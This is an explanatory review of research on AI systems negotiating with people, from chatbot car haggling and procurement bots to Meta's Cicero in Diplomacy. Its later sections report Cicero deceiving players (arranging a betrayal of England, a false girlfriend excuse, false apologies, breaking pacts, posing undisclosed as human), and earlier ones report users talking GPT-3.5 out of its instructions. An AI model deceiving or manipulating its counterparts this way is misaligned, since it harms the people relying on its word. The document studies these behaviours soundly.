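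The people who did best exploited the model's tendency to accept what they told it. It lowered its price in response to claims about the car that it had no way to check. It also tended to accept accusations that it had made a mistake, even when it had not, and its reasoning often got worse afterwards. A few people persuaded it to abandon its instructions entirely. The model also made errors without prompting. Twice it raised its price above its own previous offer for no apparent reason, and once it accepted $4,400 after proposing $40,000.

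*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports a different weakness in small OpenAI models. In a sale where the seller's minimum was $225,000, models playing the seller often disclosed that minimum early, despite instructions not to. A buyer who learns the minimum can offer exactly that. People in the same exercise consistently settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits, while GPT-4.1-mini tended towards $225,000 whether it was buying or selling.

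These results do not show what share of the surplus people can take from a chatbot, because the researchers gave neither side in the car negotiations a private limit. There was therefore no price at which a participant should have walked away, and no participant was going to receive a car. The $10,000 and $50,000 figures described the market for similar cars. If they had been the seller's and buyer's limits, an average price of $21,700 would have given the buyers 71% of the surplus.

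GPT-3.5 agreed to very different prices with people who had the same instructions and the same opening offer, so those who knew how to handle it did far better than the rest. A company could prevent the worst losses by having ordinary software reject any price below a floor, but a skilful customer could still bargain every sale down to that floor while others paid much more.

The model also lost deals by being too firm. Participants broke off about a fifth of the negotiations, commonly after the model had refused two or more times to lower its price further. Some told the researchers they were frustrated. Others were satisfied with the current price but felt they could still get it lower.

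### GPT-5 against trained negotiators

Few experiments have had recent models negotiate in open conversation with people whose reservation values the researchers knew. Fu and colleagues note that few experiments have studied bargaining between people and language models at all. The best evidence on open conversation comes from exercises Zhu and colleagues ran with business students, in which GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in a property sale and 46.2% in a job negotiation.

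The students were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. For the property sale, each received private instructions that included an outside option, then exchanged messages with GPT-5 for up to six rounds. They earned participation credit and individual feedback, and took part in a lottery for money. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students at this level performed about as well as professional negotiators. People without this training might do worse.

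Some students negotiated with a version of GPT-5 that had only its instructions. Others negotiated with a version that took two extra steps before each message. It first updated a private summary of the offers so far and of what the student seemed to want, marking which points the student had stated and which were guesses. It then set a goal for the round and chose its tactics. Its instructions for the second step were to open with an ambitious offer, to trade things worth little to it for things worth more, and to resist any offer worse than the best one the student had already made.

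Both versions of GPT-5 took significantly more of the surplus than the students did. The extra steps raised its share a little, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.21). GPT-5's advantage in haggling over a price therefore seems to come mainly from the model itself, so a company would not need elaborate software to get it.

If the 8% of sessions without a deal count as zero, and the analysed sessions were typical, GPT-5 gained about 56% of the available surplus per attempt and the students about 37%. GPT-5 took a large share without the sharp drop in agreements that had hurt the results of Facebook's toughest agent.

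The students did about as well as GPT-5 in the job negotiation, although they all faced the version with the extra steps. The main analysis included only 40 sessions, so this result is compatible with a modest advantage for either side. Several conditions also differed between the two exercises, and any of them could explain why GPT-5's advantage disappeared. In the job negotiation, the students had several issues to trade, recent coaching and randomly assigned roles. They also did it as a take-home assignment, which may have given them more time to think or a chance to get help.

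The contrast with the Osaka game, where the newer GPT-5.4 took slightly less than half of the earnings, is also hard to interpret. Everyone in that game knew what delay cost each player, so there were no private limits to guess or conceal. In the property sale, the students did not know how much GPT-5 could pay. A negotiator who opens with an extreme price and concedes slowly can make a counterpart think the limit is closer than it is. Language models may gain most from conversation when limits are private, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

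### A tough buyer and a friendly one

A company that uses a language model to negotiate can tell it how to behave. In a study from Maastricht University, Herold and colleagues examined how suppliers respond to competitive and collaborative chatbot buyers. They ran three experiments, two in a laboratory with undergraduate business students and one online with professional negotiators. In all three, participants played a supplier negotiating with a chatbot buyer that the researchers had built on ChatGPT.

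The competitive version of the chatbot won higher discounts, better payment terms and quicker deals. On a $10,000 order, an extra 3% discount costs the supplier $300. If the buyer also pays after 90 days instead of 30, and the supplier borrows at 10% a year to cover the gap, the delay costs about another $160. The experiment compared two versions of the same chatbot, so it shows what changing the instructions can achieve, but not whether a tough human buyer would have done as well.

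Suppliers trusted the collaborative version more, were more satisfied with the outcome, and were more eager to deal with it again. Part of this is unsurprising, since those suppliers also got better terms. To find out whether the chatbot's manner matters in itself, researchers would need to compare suppliers who agreed on a price with a friendly buyer to suppliers who agreed on the same price with an unfriendly one.

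The effect on future business matters whatever its cause, since Curhan and colleagues found that people who felt better about one negotiation did better in the next. A buyer that presses a regular supplier hard for a discount could lose more in later dealings than it gains, though in a one-off purchase the ill will may never affect it.

Herold and colleagues also analysed the wording of the chats. When the chatbot was competitive, the suppliers' language resembled its language more closely, and the suppliers also became more insistent and intimidating. People seem to fall into this habit even though they gain little from intimidating software, which does not get tired or offended.

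The type of purchase made no significant difference. The researchers compared non-critical items, which a company can easily replace or do without, with bottleneck items, which are hard to obtain from anyone else and whose suppliers would be expected to hold out for more. The researchers take the result as a sign that chatbots could be effective in a range of purchases, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the type of item does not matter. In a simulation, a supplier who makes concessions also does not bear the consequences of the contract.

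A buyer may be able to press for a good price without losing a supplier's trust. Negotiation theorists have long advised people to be hard on the problem and soft on the person, but people often behave as if they had to choose. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes using AI agents to test the advice, because researchers can set an agent's warmth and dominance separately and hold both steady over many negotiations. They could then test whether a warm but unyielding buyer keeps both the discount and the goodwill, which comparing a competitive buyer with a collaborative one cannot show.

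### What people expect of a machine

People's beliefs about machines in general may lead them to concede more or less to a machine. In scenario experiments by Shen and Jin (2024), people trusted an algorithm's price more than a person's and kept their counteroffers closer to it.

A buyer who defers to a machine in this way pays a higher price. If the bicycle seller in the earlier example asks for $100, a buyer might offer $60 to a person and $70 to an algorithm. If the two sides then split the difference, the buyer pays the person $80 and the algorithm $85, even though the bicycle and the seller's costs are the same.

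Fu and colleagues report that the effect was especially strong among participants from poorer backgrounds. If the same happens in real purchases, the people who can least afford it could pay more in negotiations, even when a seller gives its software identical instructions for every customer. However, the participants were responding to scenarios and had none of their own money at stake. In the car negotiations, by contrast, the average price was less than half of the opening offer. Those participants had come to an event about digital technology, and several treated the machine as a puzzle to beat.

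Sondern and colleagues (2025) also used imagined negotiations, and found that people expected less trust and lower subjective value when negotiating a job with an AI. Giving the AI an avatar did not remove the difference. But these expectations may change during an actual conversation. In the procurement experiments, trust depended on how the chatbot negotiated, and people sometimes rate a conversation with an AI more highly than one with a professional.

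Less trust could also protect people. A job candidate who expects little good faith from an employer's AI may check its claims and seek other offers. But she may also keep her priorities to herself, which would make it harder to find trades that benefit both sides. Nobody in the study by Sondern and colleagues negotiated, so the study cannot show which effect is larger.

### Persuading people to give money away

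A language model that argues well might also bargain well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

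The AI systems changed people's views more than any group of human persuaders did. They led ordinary crowd workers by 8.2 percentage points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours on topics they chose, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. In a second attempt, after practising with the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

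The advantage seems to have come from how much the AI wrote. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to messages of human length at human speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and it made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

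In the fourth experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more. Participants also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

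The result is strong evidence that an AI can get people to donate small sums, but donating differs from bargaining. The fundraiser has no price to lower, no reservation value to conceal, and no need to decide whether to accept an offer or hold out for a better one. A donor can keep the whole pound by refusing, unlike a buyer, who loses her share of the surplus if she refuses a worthwhile deal. The donor may also be glad to have given, so a donation isn't necessarily a loss. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better against AI than the groups they tested.

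Even so, persuasion could affect bargaining in a way that most of the experiments are poorly designed to detect. When researchers assign the reservation values, a student selling a property knows the lowest price she can accept, and no argument should change that. Real buyers are often unsure what a thing is worth to them. Suppose the bicycle seller convinces the buyer that an ordinary $100 bicycle is a rare model worth $130. If she pays $110, she believes she has gained $20, but she could have bought an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $10 less.

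The freedom to refuse a bad deal protects people only if they judge the deal and the alternative correctly. Researchers could test how well people do this by asking them to estimate the value of an object whose true value the researchers know, then having them bargain over it with an AI that is allowed to argue. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages in some negotiations would show whether it gains an advantage from making so many claims, as it did in the debates.

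## Cicero's results against human Diplomacy players

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in pairs, and each can offer the same alliance to several others. Meta's researchers presented Cicero as the first AI agent to play the full game, including negotiation, at a human level.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Each player commands the armies and fleets of one European power on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player can keep one unit for each centre they control. Everyone starts with three or four centres, and a player who reaches 18 wins outright.

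In each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs. They then write orders for all their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support to drive out a defender. For example, a French army can't drive a German army out of Munich on its own, but it can if an Austrian army supports the attack.

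Players need allies, but no agreement is binding. Austria can promise France its support and then order something else, and France will find out only when everyone reveals their orders.

Most games end without an outright winner. In Cicero's games, play stopped after eight game years, and player *i*, with *C*ᵢ centres, received a score of

*C*ᵢ² / (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²).

If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, their squares add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42%, and the runner-up scores 27%. The seven scores always add up to 100%.

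### Linking messages to moves

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero's design in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). They started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters and trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. The model learned to predict a player's next message from that player's earlier conversations, the board position and recent orders.

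A model trained only to imitate people can't be expected to negotiate better than they do, and it may discuss moves that are impossible or that it won't make. The researchers therefore attached an *intent* to each message, which listed the moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. During a game, a separate planning program supplied the intents. For Cicero, it used the orders Cicero currently planned to give. For the recipient, it chose the plausible move that would help Cicero most. If the intent had Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the dialogue model might ask for that support.

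The human messages in the training data came without intents, so a second model had to infer them. Players sometimes lie, which makes their actual moves a poor guide to what their messages meant. Brown, Dinan and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each conversation was to lead to an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the most suspicious 5% of turns from the second model's training data (*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). With this and two other changes, the inferred intents contained the moves mentioned in a message 97% of the time, up from 77%.

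Two expert players, both members of the Cicero team, judged messages for 126 game situations without knowing which version of the dialogue model had written them. When the model was given intents, meaning the planned moves, 93% of its messages agreed with those moves and 87% with the position on the board. For a version that saw only the conversation, the figures were 76% and 62%.

Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it played the latest plan at the end of the turn. It could therefore describe its plan accurately to an ally and drop it a minute later, breaking a commitment without having lied. Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero's dialogue "largely honest", but other researchers dispute this.

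### Why practice against copies is not enough

To plan its moves, Cicero had to predict what six people would do. Programs for chess, Go and poker learned mostly through self-play, playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play can in principle produce a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

That guarantee does not hold when a player needs allies. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either works well. But two copies of a program that practise only with each other might settle on the left, then crash when they meet people who drive on the right. Diplomacy players have similar conventions about which moves look friendly and how to respond to a betrayal. They also talk in English, which a program would be unlikely to invent on its own. Lewis and colleagues had met the same problem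 at Facebook, where the messages of two copies drifted away from human language when both were learning.

An earlier Meta program called DORA learned a version of Diplomacy without messages entirely through self-play. It became better than people at a two-player version of the game, but did poorly in seven-player games where most of the players were human.

### The planning method, piKL

Cicero's planner uses variants of a method called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It starts from a model of human play, τ, which gives the probability that a person would choose each possible set of orders, given the board and the conversation. piKL then assumes that each player *i* chooses a policy πᵢ, meaning a probability for each set of orders, to maximise

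*U*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here *u*ᵢ is the player's expected score if the others follow the policies π₋ᵢ. The second term penalizes unusual play. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*_KL, is zero if the policy matches the human one exactly and grows as the two differ more, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a large λ, the player does roughly what people usually do in that position, even if another move would score more, while with a small λ it chooses mostly by expected score.

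If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy gives each action *a* a probability proportional to

τᵢ(*a*) × exp(*Q*ᵢ(*a*) / λ),

where *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the expected score from that action. Suppose people in France's position defend 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, but attacking would raise France's expected score by 5 percentage points, or 0.05. With λ at 0.3, piKL predicts an attack with a probability of about 12%, close to the human habit. With λ at 0.01, it predicts an attack with a probability of about 94%.

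Since each player's best choice depends on what the others do, the program repeats this calculation many times, adjusting its prediction for each player to its predictions for the others. Cicero ran it separately for each opponent, because a player knows only about his own conversations. To allow for different kinds of people, it drew λ from a range that ran from 0.001 to 0.3 before adjustments for the state of the game. The estimates of expected score came from self-play in which piKL kept the games close to human play.

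Planning also protected Cicero from a simple trick. In one position, the model of human play gave a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing. The model then gave an 85% chance of Belgium, because in human games such a message usually follows a real agreement. The planner also checks whether the move is good for England, so it can reject the suggestion. GPT-3.5 had no such check when people talked it into giving away a car.

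Cicero used a small λ of 0.003 when choosing its own orders. Even if the orders that fit its conversation with an ally were ten times as likely as an alternative under the model of human play, Cicero would choose the alternative if it added more than 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points, to its expected score. Its conversations with an ally therefore did little to stop it from breaking an agreement when it could gain by doing so.

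### Filtering the messages

The dialogue model made many mistakes, so Cicero checked each draft message before sending it. A group of 16 classifiers, trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, blocked 53% of drafts in the league games. Another filter, which removed drafts that contradicted Cicero's planned orders, blocked 19%.

A third filter estimated how a message would change the recipient's moves and how that would affect Cicero's score. Telling a neighbour about a planned attack on him, for instance, gives him time to prepare. When the estimated values of eight drafts differed enough, Cicero discarded the worst three and picked one of the others at random.

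In *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes a side effect of its message filtering. When Cicero planned to attack a player, all its drafts disclosed the attack, so the filter rejected them and Cicero stopped writing to that player. In the next turn it often apologised for not having seen a message in time, and players often forgave it. Zijlstra's explanation for the silence does not fully fit the published design, because the third filter should have left five of the eight drafts. The other filters, or the part of the program that decided when to write, may have contributed.

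### Forty games in an online league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a league on webDiplomacy.net. Each turn allowed five minutes for negotiation so that a game could finish within two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with an average of 12.4% for its opponents.

Bakhtin and colleagues emphasise that Cicero's average score was more than double that of the human players. This follows from Cicero's score alone, because the seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%. If one player averages 25.8%, the other six must average (100 − 25.8)/6 = 12.4%, and any player who averages more than 25% will have more than double their opponents' average. An even share is 100/7, or 14.3%, so Cicero scored 11.5 percentage points above an even share, and its opponents averaged 1.9 points below it.

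Brown and colleagues list every player's average score. Cicero's was the fourth highest among the 46 participants who played more than one game, which puts it in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it ranked second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league, although the ranking used only each player's best three games, which favours players who played more games.

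Scores vary a lot from game to game. In a similar competition without messages, averages over 50 games had standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. If Cicero's games varied about as much, its average is clearly above an even share, but 40 games are too few to rank it precisely among the league's best human players.

### Why the score does not measure gains from trade

Two Diplomacy players can both benefit from a deal. If France and Germany agree to attack England, each may gain a centre or two. They have something like a surplus to divide, since they have to agree on who gets which centre. But everything they gain comes from England or another player, and the seven scores still add up to 100%. In the bicycle sale, the buyer and seller gain $60 between them without taking it from anyone else.

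Cicero's average score of 25.8% does not measure its share of the gains from agreements, and it does not show that people lost by dealing with Cicero. Some of its allies probably finished with more than they would have won alone. The published averages cannot confirm this because they combine the players who worked with Cicero and those it attacked.

Refusing a deal also protects a Diplomacy player much less than it protects a buyer. The bicycle buyer keeps her $100 if she walks away, but a player who turns down an alliance stays on the board, where the player he refused may join a neighbour and attack him. The league results show that an AI can compete with people for allies, but they provide little evidence about whether people would gain from trading with an AI that bargains better than they do.

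### Diplomacy without messages

Cicero's score reflects both its moves and its conversation, but a separate tournament shows how well agents can do through moves alone. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested agents in a version of Diplomacy without messages. Players can still signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's army that does not need help.

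Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The players knew that one of the seven was an AI but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held close to human play | 27% ± 4 |
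| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but held less closely | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of human players | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | Self-play with no human data | 13% ± 3 |

The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest averages of the 48 participants who played more than two games. The researchers caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, one of whom averaged 25% over 13 games.

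DORA scored slightly below an even share. Three experts reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which was which, and all three thought DORA cooperated badly. One noted that it did not seem to expect people to be vindictive. A person DORA had attacked might take revenge even when another move would earn more points, which a copy of DORA would have no reason to do.

Diplodocus sent no messages and scored about as much as Cicero, which sent 5,277. This does not show that Cicero's messages were useless, because the people in Diplodocus's tournament could not talk either, and the players and game lengths differed. In Cicero's league, a silent agent would have faced six people who could all make plans with one another. Cicero's messages may have kept it from being left out of those plans, while its moves earned most of the extra points.

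Diplodocus also misled people without words. Zijlstra describes a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, then built fleets, which are little threat to Austria, and repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus may not have planned to deceive him, despite appearances. One of the expert reviewers thought that Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn, so the friendly moves may have fitted its plans when it made them.

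### How much the conversation contributed

Supporting another player's move in Diplomacy only helps if that player makes the move. Brown and colleagues report that in the league games, 2.6 supports per game between Cicero and other players matched the move that was made. The number would have been 2.1 if Cicero had played the orders it planned before each round of talks, and it was 3.5 for the human players. Talking helped Cicero coordinate, but it still coordinated less than people did, so better teamwork probably does not explain its high score.

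The researchers also ran simulated games. Against six programs that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32.0%, and a version that sent no messages scored 13.7%. This gap is weak evidence that conversation helps as much against people, because the imitators responded mainly to the number of messages, and people would presumably care more about the content. A version of Cicero that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%, and it did no worse when the researchers removed the intents and all the filters.

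Six copies of Cicero were harder to persuade with messages. Against them, a version that neither sent nor considered messages scored 10.5%, compared with an even share of 14.3%. A version that could exchange messages, but estimated expected scores only from human games and not from self-play, scored 8.2%. Judging positions well mattered at least as much as conversation in these games. Researchers could test whether this is also true against human opponents by having people play a version in which Cicero chooses the moves and a person writes the messages.

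### Undisclosed identity and five-minute talks

Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against an AI. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers revealed Cicero's identity only after the experiment. They wanted to see whether it could pass as a person, and they expected players who knew to treat it differently. In earlier games without messages, several players had said they tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. No player's messages during the league games suggested that the player had recognised Cicero, though one voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game.

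Cicero might well have scored lower if players had known it was an AI. In the study by Dvorak and colleagues, people made slightly less generous decisions when they knew they faced ChatGPT. A slight preference for human allies could hurt an AI far more in Diplomacy, because if all six human players share it, the AI can be left without any partner.

The short negotiation periods probably helped Cicero too. It ran its conversation with each opponent on a separate machine and took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, so it could negotiate with all six at once, while each person had to type one message at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting an AI to human speed and message length eliminated its advantage over expert debaters.

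Opponents also had little time to notice mistakes. In a test game, Cicero asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move as if it had been Italy's idea. The researchers suspect that such errors didn't reveal Cicero as an AI because players were short of time and people make similar mistakes. They suggest that games with longer talks would be a harder test, because players usually negotiate in more detail. Cicero also judged each message only by its likely effect on the current turn and did not consider how it might affect its relationship with the other player several turns later.

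### Later systems

Other researchers have since had Cicero play 24 more games with people, partly to study how it persuades and deceives. Its league result remains a standard reference point, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites Cicero as its example of a system that competed successfully against people.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game, so researchers can now have models negotiate with each other at little cost. Games between models cannot show whether a person would trust a current model again after it broke an agreement. Testing that would require entering a model in a league of human players, like the one Cicero joined in 2022, ideally with longer talks and with the other six players knowing it is an AI.

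## Lying, promise-keeping and persuasion in Cicero's games

Researchers disagree about how honest Cicero was in its league games. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that the planner kept Cicero's messages "largely honest and helpful", and Mike Lewis, one of its developers, said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts from Cicero's games for *AI Deception*, their survey of AI systems that mislead people, and called Cicero "an expert liar".

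Park and colleagues define deception broadly, as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. The definition does not require a system to have beliefs or intentions, so it covers more than lies in the strict sense.

### Two betrayals

In the first example, Cicero played France with human players. It suggested to Germany that either France or Germany should invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed to do it. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to support England in the North Sea. Once England had accepted, Cicero wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him" (quoted in Park and O'Gara's 2023 summary, also titled *AI Deception*).

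Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot have made an honest promise and then changed its mind, because it had arranged the attack before it approached England. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

In the second example, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, but attacked anyway. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then turn on Austria. Cicero clearly broke its commitment, but the agreement may have matched its plans when it was made.

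Park and colleagues also give an example unrelated to moves in the game. Cicero went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. In a statement to the news agency AFP, Meta did not contest the claims of deception, according to SpaceDaily. It described Cicero as "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the research in its products.

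### How an honest message could become a false promise

Cicero's design offers evidence for both sides. It based its messages on the orders it planned to give that turn, so most of them should have been true when sent. But it recalculated its plan after every message and did not have to tell the other players when the plan changed.

Promises about later turns had an even weaker connection to Cicero's plans. The planner chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players supplied the moves for future turns. If Cicero agreed not to attack Russia next year, it was predicting what a person in its position would probably do. When next year came, the planner chose the orders that scored best and gave little weight to the old agreement.

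The filters also did more to protect Cicero's score than to keep its listeners informed. In the paper by Dharna and colleagues, Zijlstra blames message filtering for Cicero's silence before an attack. That silence is an omission, but Cicero's later apology for not having seen a message is a false statement, like its mention of a girlfriend, and no check against planned orders would catch it.

Another filter looked for messages that contradicted Cicero's plan, but it caught only 65% of them in a test by Bakhtin and colleagues. In a different test, about 7% of unfiltered messages contradicted the plan. If both figures held in real games, around 3% of the messages Cicero sent, or about four per game, would have contradicted its plan. The risk was probably higher when Cicero planned an attack, because the dialogue model had learned from people, who seldom announce their attacks.

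The promise to England could have come from an error of this kind. Cicero recalculated its plan so often that it could also have switched from attacking England to supporting it and back again. Park and colleagues rule out a single change of plan after an honest promise, but the order of the messages is consistent with two changes. A record of Cicero's planned orders when it wrote to England would show which explanation is right.

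"Premeditated" is therefore a stronger claim than the transcript supports. "Never intentionally backstab" is also hard to defend, because Cicero was built to abandon an ally whenever another move scored sufficiently better. Either way, England ended up with a false belief, which is enough for deception as Park and colleagues define it. But they selected their examples and did not count how often Cicero deceived other players, so the examples cannot show whether it was more or less honest than its human opponents.

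### Twenty-four games with known bots

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the other places. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited the people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Most games lasted 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation in each.

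Unlike Meta's players, these people knew from the start that they would face an AI. They guessed throughout the game which opponents were human. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each one they received as true or a lie. Before each round of talks, they entered the orders they planned to give. The researchers took Cicero's plans directly from the program.

To compare words with moves, the researchers trained a parser, a program that turns sentences into a formal description of their meaning. They had people annotate 8,878 utterances from earlier games to teach it the language of Diplomacy. Suppose a message commits player *i* to an order *a*. The detector reports a broken commitment if *a* is not among *i*'s final orders:

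*a* ∉ *F*ᵢ.

If player *i* suggests an order *a* to player *j*, the detector counts it as successful persuasion if *j* gives that order without having planned it before the talks:

*a* ∈ *F*ⱼ and *a* ∉ *P*ⱼ,

where *P*ⱼ is *j*'s initial plan. For example, if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but moved to Sweden after England suggested it, England persuaded Germany. If Germany agreed to enter Sweden and then went to Denmark to stop a French attack, Germany broke a commitment, even if it meant to keep its word when it gave it.

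| Sender and recipient | Person to person | Person to Cicero | Cicero to person | Cicero to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,276 | 5,151 | 6,960 | 13,319 |
| Broken commitments detected | 35 (1.5%) | 63 (1.2%) | 53 (0.8%) | 77 (0.6%) |
| Messages the sender marked as lies | 45 (2.0%) | 273 (5.3%) | not available | not available |
| Messages the recipient marked as lies | 162 (7.1%) | not available | 1,005 (14.4%) | not available |
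| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 21.1% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 7.0% |

### Who broke more promises

Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, according to an automated detector, about half the rate at which people broke commitments to each other. But in a sample of 4,792 messages that experts checked, only 20 of the detector's 39 flags were correct (a precision of 0.51), and it missed 8 of the 28 cases the experts found. The comparison would still hold if the detector made the same mistakes with Cicero and with people, but the researchers do not report its precision separately for each. The parser sometimes misread short replies such as "Sure", so a difference in writing style could account for some of the gap.

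Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person did, which would lower its rate of broken commitments per message even if it broke just as many. Each game had two to four people, so there must have been between 262 and 282 pairings in which a Cicero could write to a person, and between 132 and 152 in which one person could write to another. Over a whole game, Cicero therefore broke about 0.2 commitments per pairing, and people broke about 0.25. Because the detector is so unreliable, this is weak evidence that Cicero kept its word better than people did.

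Both rates cover only deception about moves. The detector would miss the broken pact with Russia, because an agreement not to attack doesn't specify an order, and it would miss the silence before an attack. For an earlier study, some of the same researchers had people mark their own lies in 12 games without bots, and only 286 of the 842 lies were about moves. Others were false excuses or false declarations of loyalty.

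A rate per message also makes broken promises look rarer than they are, because most messages contain no promise. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of a newer game of negotiation and conquest, instead measured how often players followed through on their promises. People followed through 65.4% of the time and the standard language-model agents 70.2%, with overlapping margins of error. These results also give little reason to think people are more reliable than AI agents in games that reward betrayal.

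### Who was suspected of lying

People judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, twice the figure for messages from other people. These judgments were unreliable. Senders had marked as lies only five of the 162 messages from people that recipients suspected. Random guessing would have produced about three, since 2% of the messages were lies.

People may have suspected Cicero because they knew bots were present, or because its messages made less sense. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's messages over a game are "garbage" and do not reflect what it is doing. That is harsher than the measured rate of broken commitments suggests, but a confused remark about last turn's moves could easily look like a lie without breaking any promise. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated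 transparently, and 17% said the same of the AIs. About half disagreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs.

People were also less honest with Cicero than with each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people lied to Cicero in 3.7% of messages and to other people in 0.6%, which suggests a sixfold difference. But they divided both numbers by all 7,395 messages that people sent. People sent far more messages to Cicero, so each count should be divided by the messages sent to that kind of recipient:

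273 / 5,151 = 5.3% and 45 / 2,276 = 2.0%.

People were therefore about 2.7 times as likely to lie in a message to Cicero. The researchers think players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. Cicero may also have been a more tempting target because it was often winning.

The players' own labels also have limits. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages from people and agreed with only 3 of the 75 that senders had marked as lies, but they identified 13 lies that senders had not marked. In one case, France promised to keep out of Burgundy, marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. France may well have been sincere at the time. The sender's label is better evidence of a lie than the final orders are, though the orders are better evidence that a player broke a commitment.

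### Software that flags deceptive offers

The same group has tried to help people spot deceptive offers. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's estimates of expected score to test whether an offer is too good to be true. Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises something in return. The method calculates three quantities, which the researchers call bait, switch and edge:

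- bait = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ)
- switch = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)
- edge = *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

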